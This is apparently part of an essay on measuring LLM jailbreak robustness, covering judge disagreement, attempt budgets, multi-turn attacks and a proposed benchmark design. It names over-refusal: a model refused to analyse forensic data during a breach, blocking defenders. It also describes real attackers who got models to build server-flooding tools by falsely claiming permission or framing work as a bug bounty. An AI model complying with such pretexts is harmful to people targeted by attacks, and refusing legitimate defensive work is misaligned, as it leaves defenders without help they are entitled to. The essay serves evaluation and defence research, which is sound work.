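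The last row of the table involves no jailbreak. When given each request once, Llama 2 gave no answer that any judge counted as harmful. When each request was repeated 100 times, an informal check by hand found harmful answers to about 42% of the requests. An attack that gets 100 attempts should therefore be compared with 100 plain requests, since comparing it with one would credit the attack with successes that come from asking again.

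Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatches to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. The comparison would be meaningless even if both numbers were accurate.

Judges also miss harmful answers. In Biroli's study, one judge flagged 4.4% of the answers as harmful and another flagged 0.3%. A blind manual check found that only 14% of the first judge's flags were right, compared with 79% of the second's. About 3% of the answers that both judges passed were also harmful, with a plausible range of 1 to 9%. Because the judges passed most answers, the harmful ones they missed could outnumber the ones they caught.

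Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million answers. Attack success rates differed between the judges by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so using one judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. They recommend using several judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence.

They also warn that most lists of harmful requests are too short. If an attack works on 75 of 150 requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 42 to 58%. Apparently minor details of the set-up also matter. When they varied the chat template, the model's numerical precision and the filter on permitted tokens, the success rate of GCG on Llama-3.1 8B ranged from 71 to 85%. Removing the standing instructions lowered the success rate to 47%.

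Attacks have settings, and studies often report results for only one configuration. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of PAIR with three versions of the instructions for its attacking model. The best version worked on 69% of requests to Mistral-7B, but 88% of the requests succeeded with at least one of the three. An attacker can try all three, so the higher figure is a better measure of the risk.

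An attack's success also depends on whether it uses one message or several. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) covers tests of 15 commercial models by Cisco, a networking company. Attacks in a single message succeeded 2.2 to 64.9% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over several turns succeeded 7.9 to 88.3% of the time. The two tests also ranked the models differently. A limit on attempts therefore means little unless the researchers also say what an attempt can include.

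### What real attackers do

An attacker who can send 10,000 variants of a request may have no reason to do so. The best direct evidence comes from Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, for which Cisco's security research group studied prompt logs and other files left behind by attackers who used tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (August 4, 2026) reports that the attackers had exposed this material online by accident.

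Most of the time, an attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Others said they owned the equipment, or described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay people to find weaknesses. Some split a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks across several sessions. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding.

In one case, a user who claimed to be testing a home network's defenses got a model to build tools for flooding servers with traffic. The model began to object as signs of the real purpose appeared, but it had already delivered the basic tools. The user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. In another case, a model said a bulk email scheme was close to phishing, then withdrew the objection when the user claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former customers.

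Most of these methods add a false explanation to a request instead of changing its surface. A model that refused every misspelt, translated or past-tense version of a harmful request would still be vulnerable to them. One group came closer to a surface change by building a platform that used neutral verbs in place of openly malicious ones. This worked well, as one would expect if refusals depend partly on cue words.

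The logs can't show how common each method is, because they come only from attackers careless enough to expose them, and more careful attackers may work differently. The logs are also about cyberattacks, where the same request can come from a criminal or from someone protecting a network. A claim of permission would be much less plausible in a request for a biological weapon, so someone seeking one might have more reason to disguise the request.

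Attackers may also be using simple lies only because simple lies work. One attacker gave up on a model that refused and switched to one without safeguards, which completed the task. If developers made false claims of permission less effective, some attackers might turn to rewording, but others would probably change models. Closing the gap on surface changes would probably prevent only a small part of the misuse that Cisco Talos observed.

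### A test that would be fair to all four views

A fair test should give each approach a chance to show its strengths and expose its weaknesses. Many of the parts already exist. Beyer and colleagues call for matched budgets, separate training and test data, and over-refusal figures alongside attack success, while Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several numbers of attempts. A test of surface changes could combine these as follows:

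1. **Hold out whole families.** Train on four of the five families of surface change (spelling, tense and paraphrase, style, language, and encoding) and test on the fifth. Repeat until each family has been the one left out. Use different harmful requests for training and testing, and different programs to reword them.
2. **Fix the number of attempts.** Report the share of requests broken after 1, 20, 100 and 1,000 attempts, with the same limits for every defence. Send the unaltered request equally often as a baseline.
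3. **Let the attacker adapt.** Give the attacker full knowledge of the defence and let it revise each attempt in response to the last. It must stay within the held-out family and preserve the meaning of the request, and people should check a sample to confirm that it does.
4. **Reword harmless requests too.** Pair every harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, apply the same surface change to both, and report how often the model refuses the harmless one.
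5. **Allow one quick repair.** Show the developers one successful attack from the held-out family and give them a day to respond. Then repeat the test with new variants and new harmless requests.
6. **Check the judges.** Use at least two, and have people review every apparent success and a random sample of the answers that the judges passed.

Evaluators should also test the adaptive attacker against a model with no added defence. If it rarely succeeds there, a low success rate against the defended models is weak evidence that they are safe. For languages and encodings, the harmless requests also show whether the model can understand the altered text.

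Measuring responses to harmless requests matters because a defence can otherwise score well by refusing too much. Niloy and Rahaman found that a standing reminder to refuse harmful requests cut attack success on Mistral-7B from 50% to 10%, but they didn't measure its effect on harmless ones. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes how such refusals hinder people who defend networks. During a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data.

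A list of about 1,000 harmful requests would reduce the statistical uncertainty to roughly three percentage points either way, compared with eight for a list of 150. Making 1,000 attempts at each request would be expensive, but researchers could make 100 and use Feng and colleagues' method to estimate the results of the rest. To check the estimate, they would need to make all 1,000 attempts on a smaller sample of requests, particularly for an adaptive attacker, whose attempts aren't independent.

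The four views predict different results. If wider training data is enough, attack success on the held-out family should fall nearly as far as on the families used in training. Adversarial training should have its clearest advantage against the adaptive attacker, especially at 100 and 1,000 attempts. Sceptics expect attackers' success to keep rising with more attempts, whichever training method the developers used. Fast blocking may do no better than the others at first, but it should do much better after the repair, without refusing many more harmless requests.

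Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing each type of harm separately, which would also let developers set a different pass mark for each. For requests about biological weapons, a developer might require the model to withstand 1,000 adaptive attempts and accept many wrong refusals. For fake product reviews, it might look only at the first few attempts and allow very few wrong refusals. The developer should publish these pass marks before the test, so that nobody can choose them after seeing the results.
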